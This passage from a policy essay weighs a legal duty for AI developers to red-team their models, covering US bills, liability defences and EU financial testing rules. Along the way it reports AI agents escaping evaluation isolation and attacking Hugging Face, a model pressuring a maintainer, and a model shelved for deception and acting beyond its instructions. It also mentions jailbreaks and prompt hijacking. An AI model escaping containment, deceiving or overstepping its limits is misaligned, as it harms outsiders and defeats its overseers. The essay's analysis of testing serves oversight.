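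According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the evaluators would be embedded in the companies. The threshold for covered models would fall to 10^25 operations, which would match the EU's threshold and cover models trained with a tenth of the computing power that SB 53 now requires. Having the state assign evaluators would also prevent a developer from picking a friendly one, which the Massachusetts text does not rule out.

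A companion bill, SB 27, would require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among research, serving customers and reducing risk, and to have the figures independently verified. The verifier would check how the company used its computers, which is closer to a financial audit than to red teaming. Both bills are at the start of the legislative process, and their text may change a lot.

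### The proposals in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. As introduced, the bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and submit to independent third-party audits, according to Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*. It covered companies based on their spending on AI research and development, according to a statement published by Capitol Releases. SB 53 instead uses training computation and revenue. A spending test may be easier to apply to a company with many models, but it doesn't identify which models need testing.

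CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes the July bill as requiring companies to submit their models to audits, but doesn't specify whether anyone would attack the models. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, uses an even broader term, "third-party assessment", for a range of activities in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI systems.

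Trahan has since revised the bill, without Obernolte as a formal backer. The revised version relies on independent verification organisations and contains no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three federal proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on these organisations, but it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A developer that had never red-teamed its model would then risk being unable to release it, as well as being fined.

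The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

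The SAFE draft comes closest to covering dangers like the Hugging Face attack, because it applies to models that a company deploys only internally. But that attack happened during an evaluation. Requiring tests before deployment would not by itself make the tests safe, and it could lead to more tests like the one that went wrong. The draft would also need rules on how evaluators isolate and monitor the models they test.

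The Great American AI Act would override many stronger state laws, which the three proposals would leave in place. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the Act as a discussion draft from which Obernolte and Trahan took the core of the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's federal testing programme would be voluntary. If Congress passed it as written, the draft could displace at least some state testing rules without replacing them with a federal duty to test.

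The Great American AI Act was still a draft in December, and no member of Congress had formally introduced it. Bills that have not passed will lapse when a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, so supporters of any of these proposals will have to introduce or reintroduce them.

### Testing as a legal defence

Texas doesn't require private companies to red-team anything, but they may benefit legally if they do. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has been in force since 1 January 2026 and applies to small companies as well as frontier developers, so it could cover the email assistant. The act forbids developing or deploying AI for certain purposes, such as inciting self-harm or unlawfully discriminating. After giving a company 60 days to correct a violation, the attorney general can seek penalties of $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation it cannot correct.

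A company can escape liability if it discovers the violation in one of several ways, including through "adversarial testing or red-team testing". This defence is of limited use because most of the prohibitions depend on intent. Suppose a red team finds that the email assistant can be tricked into encouraging self-harm. The company almost certainly didn't design it to do that, so it probably hasn't broken the law and doesn't need the defence. The defence might help a large company whose testers uncover something that a rogue team built deliberately, but this must be rare.

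Colorado's 2024 AI Act offered a stronger incentive to red team. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that play a large part in important decisions, such as hiring and lending, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. A company can breach a duty of care by accident, and a red team's discovery is most likely to matter in those cases. Colorado's defence also required more of the company, which had to fix the violation and follow a recognised risk management framework, while the Texas defence depends on how the company discovered the problem.

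Colorado's legislators postponed the act's start date from February to 30 June 2026 and reconsidered its provisions that year, so a company should check the current text before relying on the defence. The 2024 version is still a useful model for other states because it rewards companies for fixing the problems their testers find.

Neither state prescribes a format for recording red teaming. But a company that claims the defence must show how it discovered the violation, and Colorado also requires it to show that it fixed the problem. The natural evidence would be a dated log of the attack, the fix and a retest that no longer produced the violation. Without records of its red teaming, a company could find the defence very hard to prove.

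## Arguments for and against a legal duty to red-team

The full argument for making developers red-team their models by law has five premises:

1. Failures of AI systems harm people outside the company that built them.
2. Red teaming finds serious failures that other checks miss.
3. Developers left alone will test too little or report the results selectively.
4. A law can specify the duty well enough to enforce it.
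5. The benefits exceed the costs.

An opponent can rebut the argument by refuting any one of these premises. But a premise can be true of one kind of developer and false of another, so an objection that applies to the maker of an email assistant may not apply to OpenAI.

### Harm to people outside the company

A bank that buys the email assistant can protect itself by asking for test results, writing a warranty into the contract, or choosing another supplier. Hugging Face had none of these options before OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July 2026, because it had no say in the evaluation that led to the attack. The open-source maintainer whom Claude Mythos 5 pressured that month was in the same position. According to TechSpot, OpenAI was one of several firms whose agents hacked other organisations. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists unauthorised access to outside databases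 among the dangers that were hypothetical when California passed SB 53 in 2025 but have since been documented.

A developer deciding how much to test will mostly count the losses it would bear itself. Suppose a $2 million exercise would cut the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point. It would prevent $10 million of harm on average, so it is well worth doing. But if the developer would pay for only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, the exercise would save it an average of $1 million, which is less than it costs, so a company that watches its budget will skip it.

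Someone who distrusts regulation could argue that the law should make developers pay for all the damage they cause and leave the testing to them. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) said of this option, after a workshop on AI testing in December 2024, that harm from AI outputs is difficult to quantify and that liability might not make companies more open about their testing. A court also can't collect more than a company owns, which matters if an accident could kill dozens of people. And a victim has to trace the harm to a particular model. After Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI's own staff needed four days to connect it to their evaluation.

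Liability could still provide most of the incentive to test where losses are modest and the victim knows whom to sue, as when a faulty email assistant costs a customer money.

### What other checks miss

Recent evidence that red-teaming is useful is stronger than the early evidence. The six early exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied all found harmful behaviour, but none stopped a release, so a critic could fairly question the value of the findings. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues broke most of 12 published defences that had looked almost perfect in earlier tests. In 2026, developers changed at least four decisions because of test results or attacks.

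| Discovery | How it came about | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak got past Claude Fable 5's safeguards | Attack on the finished product | Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases |
| OpenAI's agents escaped from isolation and attacked Hugging Face | Benchmark of hacking ability that went wrong | OpenAI slowed its development and put more urgency into monitoring and containment |
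| OpenAI's new Astra model had "critical" cybersecurity capabilities | Assessment of what the model could do | OpenAI slowed the release |
| GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor at staying within its instructions and reporting its actions | Two internal evaluations | OpenAI cancelled the release |

Only the Fable 5 case is clearly red teaming in the strict sense of attacking a system's safeguards. It's unclear from the public accounts of the two Astra decisions whether any tester played an adversary. This is a problem for a law that requires only red teaming, because a developer could spend a month trying to jailbreak a model and never run the two evaluations that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. The premise is much easier to defend if the law requires evaluation in general and includes adversarial testing as one part of it, as the EU's does.

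Red teams also miss things. CSET points out that most exercises test a single model in isolation. How much a model helps a hacker depends partly on the hacker's skill and how they use the model, which testers can imitate, but also on the network under attack, which testers can't learn about from the model alone. CSET recommends testing whole systems and adding limited releases to small groups of users, so testers can see what people actually do. Requiring both would make the duty broader and more expensive, but red teaming would be no less useful for the failures it can find.

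Finding a flaw helps only if the developer acts on it. In CSET's words, red teaming "does not improve security, it only attempts to measure it". Friedler, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, say that it works only when the organisation has already committed plans and resources to address the results. A law that required developers to red-team but not to act on the results would therefore lose most of the expected benefit.

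### What developers do without a mandate

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor on both relevant evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

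OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results is the best evidence against the third premise. The decision must have been expensive, because the model OpenAI had been preparing was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). There are other signs that developers take testing seriously. Two of the early exercises in Feffer and colleagues' sample lasted six or seven months before release. Feffer and colleagues also cite a survey of people at leading AI companies in which 98% agreed, somewhat or strongly, that such companies should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models.

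A supporter of a mandate can accept all of this and still point out that OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. OpenAI also wrote the tests, set the passing score and judged the result, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came to passing. A cancellation is also more newsworthy than an ordinary release. If a company's tests raised serious doubts about five models and it cancelled one, the public would hear about that one but might never learn that the other four had been close calls.

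OpenAI's release schedule left little time for outside testing. The company launched GPT-6 Astra in September, released two more GPT-6 models later that month, and planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October. The two Astra releases would have been less than nine weeks apart, and an outside test of 20 business days would have taken four of those weeks. GPT-6 Astra had passed OpenAI's internal checks, yet it attacked in nearly a third of its runs in AISI's simulated security challenges. That result is hard to interpret, but an independent test before launch would have given OpenAI a chance to investigate it.

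Other developers besides OpenAI have also had limited outside testing. In 2025, evaluators of two Claude models had about a week each. Stelling and colleagues rated the frameworks of twelve developers, and none of those developers had promised to let outside evaluators publish without suppression. Feffer and colleagues found that developers' public responses to research on jailbreaks were muted and mixed, and that most of the weaknesses persisted. In one of the better cases, researchers told OpenAI about an attack that made ChatGPT reveal its training data. OpenAI changed the product to make the attack less likely to work, but only after the researchers published their findings, 90 days after warning the company.

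Competition can also weaken a company's standards. In April 2025 OpenAI revised the framework that governs its testing for severe risks, adding that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Fortune (2025) reports that critics objected to this clause and to OpenAI making its previously mandatory disinformation tests voluntary. The clause supplies one of the better arguments for a law. If a developer's caution depends on its rivals' caution, a rule that binds all of them lets each be careful without losing customers to the others, at least in the countries where the rule applies.

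The premise is therefore strong for outside testing and disclosure. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra makes it harder to argue that the richest companies do too little internal testing, although cancelling one model doesn't bind a company to cancel the next.

### Security theater and the problem of saying how much is enough

Feffer and colleagues argue that when companies or officials present red teaming as an answer to every possible risk of AI, it comes close to "security theater", which makes people feel safer without making them much safer. They ask whether red teaming is "the stuff of vibes" or "the stuff of policy", concrete enough to base a regulation on.

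Critics of a legal duty point mainly to evidence that people use "red teaming" for very different activities. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 research papers by method. In 20, people wrote the attacks by hand; in 42, AI models helped to generate tests or find errors; in 14, a program searched for successful attacks by repeatedly altering a prompt; and in 28, the researchers targeted a particular weak point, such as a training step or poor support for a language. The imagined attackers ranged from someone who could only type prompts to someone who could poison the training data. A company required to "conduct red teaming" could choose the cheapest method and the weakest attacker and truthfully say that it had complied.

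Feffer and colleagues make a narrower claim than their slogan suggests. They accept that companies may do effective red teaming behind closed doors. They criticise vague public definitions and conclude that the field needs more "top-down guidance and requirements". If legislators make red teaming a condition of release, the researchers want a procedure for dealing with the problems it finds. Their argument counts heavily against a one-line mandate but gives some support to a detailed one. It rests on what companies had disclosed by 2024, and disclosure has improved in places since then.

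Defining adequate testing is a harder problem. Participants in CSET's workshop agreed that there were no best practices for red teaming, and CSET would like researchers to be able to claim that one system was red-teamed well compared with another. A regulator would need to make such a comparison to fine a company for testing badly. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues at Microsoft Research warn in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) that governments have written red teaming into policy while "we know far too little about this work or its implications".

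Part of the answer is to limit the duty to failures that people can recognise. Feffer and colleagues distinguish "consentive" risks, where people agree on what the harm is and that it should never occur, from "dissentive" ones, where they don't. Leaking private data is consentive, while hate speech is dissentive because it has many definitions. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks and 19 only with consentive ones. Research has therefore concentrated on the failures that are hardest to define in law. Attempts to prevent these failures have sometimes made models refuse harmless questions, such as where to buy a can of Coke.

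The 2023 public exercise at DEF CON shows that red-teaming results are much easier to judge when the failure is clear. Friedler and colleagues report that one of its 21 challenges, making a model reveal a hidden credit card number, drew more than 2,000 submissions, of which more than 1,000 succeeded. Nobody had to debate whether the number had appeared, but another challenge, making a model assert that some group of people was less valuable than others, left more room for argument. The EU's duty covers dangers such as help with biological weapons. Most people would agree that such help is harmful, but experts may disagree about how much help a given answer provides.

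When methods are uncertain, the law often sets a duty of care and leaves the details to professional standards. Negligence law, for example, requires surgeons to take reasonable care, and courts ask what competent surgeons would have done. The EU's AI Act similarly requires state-of-the-art evaluation and leaves most of the method to a code of practice and future technical standards. Developers can work with this arrangement. In May 2026, OpenAI published a governance framework explaining how its methods line up with both the EU's code and California's law.

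The comparison with surgery has a weakness, because surgeons had established practices for courts to consult. If red teamers have none, a duty of reasonable care may mean little more than doing what other AI companies do. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on red teaming, even firms with experience of it wanted concrete guidance, according to Feffer and colleagues. CSET wants NIST to collect and publish best practices. Until somebody does, a regulator could punish a company that ran no attacks or tested the wrong version, but would struggle to punish one that tested with mediocre skill.

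More detailed rules would encourage companies to design their tests around the rules. For example, an early draft of the EU's Code expected developers to commit a specific percentage of engineering hours to risk assessment. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a position paper filed in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that this would lock in current methods and discourage companies from automating their red teaming. A developer that found twice as many flaws in half the time would look worse under such a rule. Requiring a set number of attacks has the same defect. If the email company had to make 4,000 attempts, it could send 40 old prompts a hundred times each.

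The paper favors rules based on outcomes. For red teaming, the relevant outcome is that a model won't cause serious harm. A rule requiring this would be hard to game, but compliance would be almost impossible to check, because no finite number of clean tests can establish that a model is safe. Rules about process are easy to check but also easy to game. A workable duty probably has to specify the parts of the process that are difficult to fake, such as a complete log and a retest of every serious failure, and leave testers free to choose their attacks.

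### What a duty would cost

For the largest companies, the fees are small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit costs up to $600,000. At that price, three audits a year would cost $1.8 million, or 0.36% of revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold. The audits would pay for themselves if they reduced the yearly chance of a $1 billion catastrophe by 0.18 percentage points. This estimate leaves out staff time and delays, and attacking a model thoroughly may cost more than auditing a company's claims, but a tenfold error would not change the conclusion much.

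The same calculation gives a different answer for a small company. Suppose the worst plausible accident with the email assistant would cost $5 million. To justify $1.8 million a year, the testing would have to reduce the chance of that accident by 36 percentage points. Even the company's own exercise took 180 working days, which at $500 a day comes to $90,000, or 9% of revenue for a start-up that brings in $1 million.

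The supply of skilled testers would limit a legal duty to red-team more than money would. Suppose ten frontier developers each need outside tests of four risks three times a year, and each test occupies five people for 20 working days. The tests would take 12,000 working days a year, or about 55 people testing full time. Extending the same duty to a thousand companies would require about 5,500 people, and the few who can tell whether a model would help build a weapon might spend their time testing email assistants. The position paper on the EU's Code similarly argues that reports every six months would divert safety engineers into writing redundant documents. Narrowing the duty or training more testers would ease both problems.

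Testing can itself cause harm, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. This is a serious objection to making companies that have never run such tests start at short notice. It is a weaker objection to requiring tests from developers that already run dangerous evaluations, because the law could also set rules for containing those evaluations.

Lawyers may worry more about the written record. The email company's log lists 38 successful attacks, seven of which have no fix. If a scammer uses one of the seven, the victim's lawyer can show that the company knew about the flaw and released the product anyway. A competitor that never tested would have no such record. Under a voluntary system, careful testing can therefore increase a company's legal risk, and its lawyers may advise engineers to test less or describe their findings vaguely.

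A mandate would remove some of this unfairness, because the competitor would also have to test and keep records. Companies would still have an incentive to write vaguely, and that incentive might grow if regulators read every log. But not knowing about a flaw isn't a safe defence either, since a court could decide that a reasonable company would have looked for it. The strength of the deterrent depends largely on what the law lets courts do with the records, which legislators can change.

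### Anthropic and OpenAI over Massachusetts

The Massachusetts proposal would have outsiders assess catastrophic risks at least every 120 days, and the companies it would regulate disagree about it. Anthropic calls it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", according to Ryan, and wants states to adopt stricter rules as long as there is no federal standard. OpenAI would prefer other states to follow Illinois, which has an annual compliance audit. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Google sides with OpenAI.

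One of the two reasons OpenAI has given is that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people against the risks that worry legislators. A delay would leave defenders with older tools. But the Massachusetts text doesn't make developers wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, so any delay would be indirect, for example if the same engineers had to support the evaluators and prepare the launch. A model that finds security flaws can also help attackers. OpenAI evidently accepts that this risk can justify a delay, because in August, the month it made this argument, it was slowing the release of its Astra model over that model's cybersecurity capabilities.

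OpenAI's other reason is that states would impose inconsistent rules. Donnie Fowler, who runs its state policy, said inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion". Some differences between the three state laws that AEI covers are easy to handle. For example, a company that meets New York's deadline for reporting incidents will usually meet California's longer one too. Repeated testing would be a bigger burden. If five states each required their own evaluators three times a year, a developer would host 15 evaluations, most of which would overlap. Massachusetts alone wouldn't cause this, but states that copied it might. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 suggests that companies can at least describe their practices once for several governments.

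Fowler compares the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months. Supporters could accept the comparison, since none of the four discoveries that changed developers' decisions in 2026 came from anything like the first kind of check. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Split as Massachusetts Pushes Nation’s Toughest AI Safety Rules* (2026) identifies the crucial difference between the two laws, which is that the Massachusetts evaluators would follow their own guidelines and not the developer's.

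OpenAI and Anthropic mainly disagree about what should happen until Congress acts. OpenAI does not oppose every legal duty, since it backed the federal FRONTIER Act in July, when the bill would have required independent audits. In a September policy statement, OpenAI said it would work with other leading developers on a voluntary set of standards "with or without government support". Barry Finegold, the sponsor of the Massachusetts proposal, also thinks regulation should be a federal priority, and argues that states should step in with safeguards while supporting innovation. *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* (Moberg, 2026) reports his views from an Axios event with Anthropic's logo on the backdrop.

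OpenAI and Anthropic both have commercial reasons for their views. OpenAI would save time and money under the Illinois model, and Anthropic may expect stricter rules to burden its rivals more than itself. Legislators can't tell from these motives whether either argument is sound. The governor has competing aims too, since she is trying to attract AI companies to the state. The House passed its version of the bill 148 to 2 without the AI provisions, according to Mendelsohn.

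### Does red teaming crowd out other protections?

Researchers at Data & Society, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of technology, make an objection that would hold even if all five premises were true. They think red teaming is useful but fear that it takes attention from methods that address other harms. In Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety*, the group's policy director, Brian Chen, argues that the rise of red teaming has been "side-lining other necessary AI accountability mechanisms". He names two: impact assessments, which examine who would be affected by a system and how, and participatory governance, which gives those people a say in decisions about it.

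Suppose a company uses an AI system to choose tenants for its flats. A red team might trick the system into revealing an applicant's bank details, but it would be much less likely to discover that the system rejects people from certain neighbourhoods because its training data reflect decades of discrimination. It also wouldn't ask whether the company should use AI for this decision at all. *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf, 2023) notes that the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had five principles. Red teaming serves the one on safe and effective systems but can't satisfy the other four, which cover discrimination, privacy, explanations, and access to a human alternative.

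Public red-teaming events don't solve this problem. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh and colleagues did 26 interviews and observed three such events. They conclude that the events limit the public to judging systems that companies have already built, when people could be helping to shape systems still in development. The DEF CON exercise drew more than 2,200 participants, but the organisers had fixed all 21 challenges in advance, so participants couldn't choose which harms to look for.

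The researchers make a good case that red teaming can't replace these other methods, but they offer less evidence that it has displaced them. Ranjit Singh told Axios that money for safety is scarce, and that red teaming has an advantage because it is well established and easy for companies to focus on. That explanation is plausible, but none of these works confirms it with an example of a legislature that dropped a requirement for impact assessments because it had adopted one for red teaming. The EU's AI Act has duties for high-risk systems as well as a testing duty for the most capable models, which shows that a legislature can adopt both.

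Data & Society therefore recommends combining red teaming with impact assessments, external audits and public consultation. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, is more sceptical and extends the objection to audits. It argues that audits risk entrenching the industry's power and drawing attention away from structural responses, and that they place the main burden of holding companies accountable on the people with the fewest resources. By contrast, the coalition whose letter Americans for Responsible Innovation published wants Congress to require independent audits. Civil-society groups disagree about how much testing and auditing can achieve, but few would leave developers to regulate themselves.

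### Which developers the argument covers

The premises hold to different degrees for different developers.

| Developer | Harm to outsiders | Testing finds what other checks miss | Too little testing without a law | Duty clear enough to enforce | Benefits exceed costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of the most capable closed models | Documented | Yes | Yes for outside tests and disclosure; less clear for internal tests | Yes, for severe and well-defined harms | Very probably |
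| Makers of highly capable open-weight models | Likely, if the model is dangerous | Yes for capabilities, less for safeguards | Unclear | Yes, for tests before release | Probably |
| Small companies building on another firm's model | Sometimes | Yes, for flaws in the product | Unclear, since customers can demand tests | Yes, for narrow failures such as data leaks | Only for cheap internal tests |
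| Makers of specialised scientific models | In a few fields | Largely unknown | Unknown | Not yet | Unknown |

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and retrain it to stop refusing requests, and the developer can't close their accounts or add a filter later. Measuring what the model can do without its refusals therefore reveals much more about the danger it poses than attacking those refusals does. The testing has to happen before release because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. A threshold based on computing power would address the usual worry that a duty would crush universities and volunteers who give their models away, because most of them would fall below it. A developer that can afford to train a model above the EU's threshold can generally afford to test it. A revenue threshold like California's would exempt a rich laboratory that earns nothing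 from a dangerous free model.

Most of the serious dangers in the small company's email assistant come from the underlying model, and the model's developer can better test for them. The small company is responsible for what it has added, such as access to a mailbox. Spending a few days trying to hijack the assistant with hidden instructions would cost little and would probably reveal a weakness. That may justify a general duty of reasonable care, but it doesn't justify sending in outside evaluators every four months.

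A legal duty to red-team is hardest to apply to specialised models, such as those that scientists use to design proteins. CSET notes that discussions of red teaming often leave these models out, and that some red-teaming methods don't apply to them or haven't been tried on them. Trying to talk a chatbot out of its refusals has no obvious equivalent for a model that takes in one protein sequence and returns another. If legislators applied a duty written for chatbots to specialised models, developers might have to run tests that reveal nothing about the harm those models could do.

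## How a legal duty could be designed

Legislators who want to make AI developers red-team their models can borrow from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). The law has applied since January 2025 and requires the most important financial firms to undergo "threat-led penetration testing", which is a form of red teaming. Testers study the criminals and hostile states most likely to attack a particular bank, then imitate their attacks on its live systems. The bank's security staff don't know that the attack is a test.

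### Compulsory red teaming in finance

The main rules are in Articles 26 and 27 of DORA (EUR-Lex), and the details are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025). A public authority selects the firms, starting from a list that includes systemically important banks, clearing houses, the largest exchanges and insurers, and payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. It can excuse firms whose risks don't justify a test and add firms that aren't on the list. Each selected firm undergoes a test at least every three years unless the authority changes the interval.

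| Stage | Time | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Up to six months after the authority's notice | The firm's management body, then the authority |
| Research on likely attackers | About four weeks | The authority |
| Attack | At least 12 weeks | The firm and the authority approve the plan |
| Reports and joint replay of the attack | Up to ten weeks | The authority checks that the reports are complete |
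| Summary and repair plan | Up to eight weeks after that check | The authority approves the summary |

To set the scope, the firm lists all of its critical or important functions, such as processing payments, and gives a reason for each one it leaves out. Outside specialists then propose attack scenarios, and the firm chooses at least three. If the testers get stuck, the firm can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, but the testers' report must mention it. The report also covers the attacks that failed.

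An outside team needs a manager with five years' experience, at least two other testers with two years each, and five references from earlier work. A firm can use its own employees if the authority approves, but every third test must use outsiders. The large banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly must always use outsiders. A mixed team counts as internal, so a bank can't satisfy the rule by adding one outside consultant to its own team.

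The repair plan must give the cause of each finding, the proposed fix, its expected completion date, the staff responsible, and the risk of not fixing the flaw. The authority then issues an attestation that the test followed the rules. The attestation lists the dates, the functions in scope, any of those the testers did not test, and whether the team was internal. It does not state that the bank is secure. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), the ECB can end a test that breaks the rules and order a new one, or refuse the attestation.

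The technical standards took effect only in July 2025, and one test can take more than a year, so evidence on results comes mostly from older programmes. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 similar assessments of British financial firms. The testers succeeded with 469 tactics, or about 36 per assessment. Many of the weaknesses were basic, such as unpatched software, passwords kept in spreadsheets, and help desks that barely checked who was calling. FIN.'s *Regulators publish cyber findings for 2024* reports that the previous round, in the programme's tenth year, also found gaps in basic defences. The tests find serious flaws even in firms that have strong reasons to be secure. But neither summary compares tested firms with untested ones, so they don't show whether the sector is getting safer.

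SureCloud, a compliance vendor, puts the price of a DORA test at £200,000 or more, compared with £10,000 to £50,000 for most ordinary penetration tests. The estimate is rough, but a large bank could afford even several times £200,000 once every three years.

Finding skilled testers is harder than finding the money to pay them. *Comparing the TIBER-EU Framework with Other Established Non-EU TLPT Frameworks* (2026), from Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, reports that firms consulted on the EU standards thought the requirements for testers too strict for such a small market. It also cites a May 2026 Bank of Italy paper that found a shortage of skilled professionals. The MFSA's partial remedy is to consider testers' experience from similar programmes in Britain, Canada, Hong Kong and Singapore. The standards also let a firm hire less qualified testers in exceptional circumstances if it manages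 the extra risk.

### What carries over to AI

The rule on scope would transfer easily to AI. An AI developer could list its serious risks and the settings in which it runs its models, and explain every omission to an official who can reject the explanation. The repair plan and the narrow attestation would also transfer. The attestation resembles an auditor's conclusion that a company ran the tests it says it ran. Secret tests would show whether a developer's monitoring staff notice an attack without being warned.

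DORA's rules on controlling a test may be even more useful. Before the attack, the firm assesses how the test could harm third parties. Testers may not attack systems outside the agreed scope, and the firm can suspend the test if it becomes dangerous. An AI law would need rules like these because agents attacked outsiders during capability tests at OpenAI and AISI in July 2026.

The timetable for bank tests would not suit AI models. A firm that ran the shortest permitted attack but otherwise used all the time allowed would take about 60 weeks, not counting the authority's reviews, while OpenAI planned to release two Astra models less than nine weeks apart. Banks also test systems that are already running, whereas an AI developer needs results before release. And many tests of AI models lack the clear objective that a bank's testers have, such as reaching the payment system.

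European finance also had years of practice before testing became compulsory. DNB, the Dutch central bank, has run such tests since 2016, and the ECB published a common framework in 2018. Legislators therefore based the duty on a method that regulators and testers already knew. If an AI law passed now, regulators and testers would have to develop much of the method after the duty began, so it would make sense to start with a few developers and the best-understood risks.

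### Which developers to cover

A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply, and developers can predict whether a model will cross it. But Brundage and colleagues warn that the computing power used for pre-training, the first phase of training, is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. A law that counts only pre-training would miss the growing gains from reinforcement learning, a later phase of training, and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers.

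A revenue threshold exempts start-ups but can miss a rich laboratory such as Safe Superintelligence, which Brundage and colleagues cite as a developer that doesn't prioritise releasing products. A duty based on use would cover the email assistant if hospitals or banks relied on it. However, regulators would have to track thousands of products, and a dangerous model could fall outside the duty until somebody put it to a regulated use.

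Finance regulators use measurable thresholds and then use judgement to correct the results. An AI regulator could similarly presume that the duty covers any model above a computing threshold, quickly exempt plainly harmless models, and add dangerous ones below it, including specialised models for biology. However, the regulator would need staff who understand the models, and developers near the threshold would be less certain whether the duty covered them.

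### What to require, and when

DORA fixes the process but lets the attacks vary from firm to firm. This is a good compromise for AI too, because a list of compulsory attacks would soon be out of date. Brundage and colleagues would put lasting goals in the rules and let the methods change. They also mention proposals for governments to set a maximum level of risk and let private bodies find efficient ways to stay below it. Such a rule would give developers more freedom, but regulators would struggle to check compliance.

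Testing every model at length before release causes delays, but testing less often leaves models in use for longer before anyone examines them in depth. Suppose a developer releases six models a year. A 20-day outside test before each release would take 120 working days, nearly half the working year. A 60-day test once a year, with a five-day check before each release, would take 90 days and allow one much deeper investigation. But if a model were released at a random point in the year, an average of six months would pass before that investigation began.

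Requiring tests after major changes focuses effort where risk is most likely to have grown, but developers will tend to call their changes minor unless the law defines "major". Adding tools, removing a filter, retraining the model and a serious incident would all be sensible triggers for testing.

Finance law combines these approaches. *DORA*, guidance from Austria's financial regulator (FMA), lists tests at least once a year for critical systems, tests after larger changes or incidents, and a full red-team exercise every three years for the most critical firms. Clearing houses and securities depositories must also check for vulnerabilities before every deployment. An AI law could require a short check before each release and a deeper test at intervals or after a major change. The short check should also come before a company uses a model internally. Otherwise, a model the company never plans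 to release, like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, would never trigger a test.

### Who tests and who pays

A company's own testers know the system best and can start immediately, but they are judging their employer's product. Private evaluators are more independent, although they may soften their findings if they need the developer's permission to test its next model. Government testers don't need repeat business and may have access to secret information about weapons, but they depend on public budgets and can have accidents too, as AISI did.

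A shortage of testers limits every option that relies on outside organisations. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialised evaluation organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff working on the most capable models. AISI had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while METR had between 21 and 50 employees. A realistic division of work would have the company's own team test minor updates and private evaluators test new models, and would reserve government testers for weapons and other subjects that require secrecy.

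A developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator can drop one it finds too critical. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. They propose that the leading AI companies pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the evaluators, and rotate them between companies.

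At mid-2025 spending levels, each leading company would have paid about $10 million to $50 million. Even the lower figure would cover several audits at Brundage and colleagues' second assurance level, which they price at $1 million or more. Because the fund would be voluntary, a company unhappy with its evaluators could stop paying. A compulsory levy would prevent this, but it would need a definition of AI spending that companies can't avoid by relabelling a data centre.

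Insurers could pay for the tests instead, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But some insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, and an insurer that doesn't cover a catastrophe has no reason to pay for tests that might prevent it. Brundage and colleagues find little evidence on how well any of the alternatives work and don't recommend one. A law could start with the smallest useful change, which is to let the developer pay but have the regulator choose the evaluator.

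### Who accredits and disciplines the auditors

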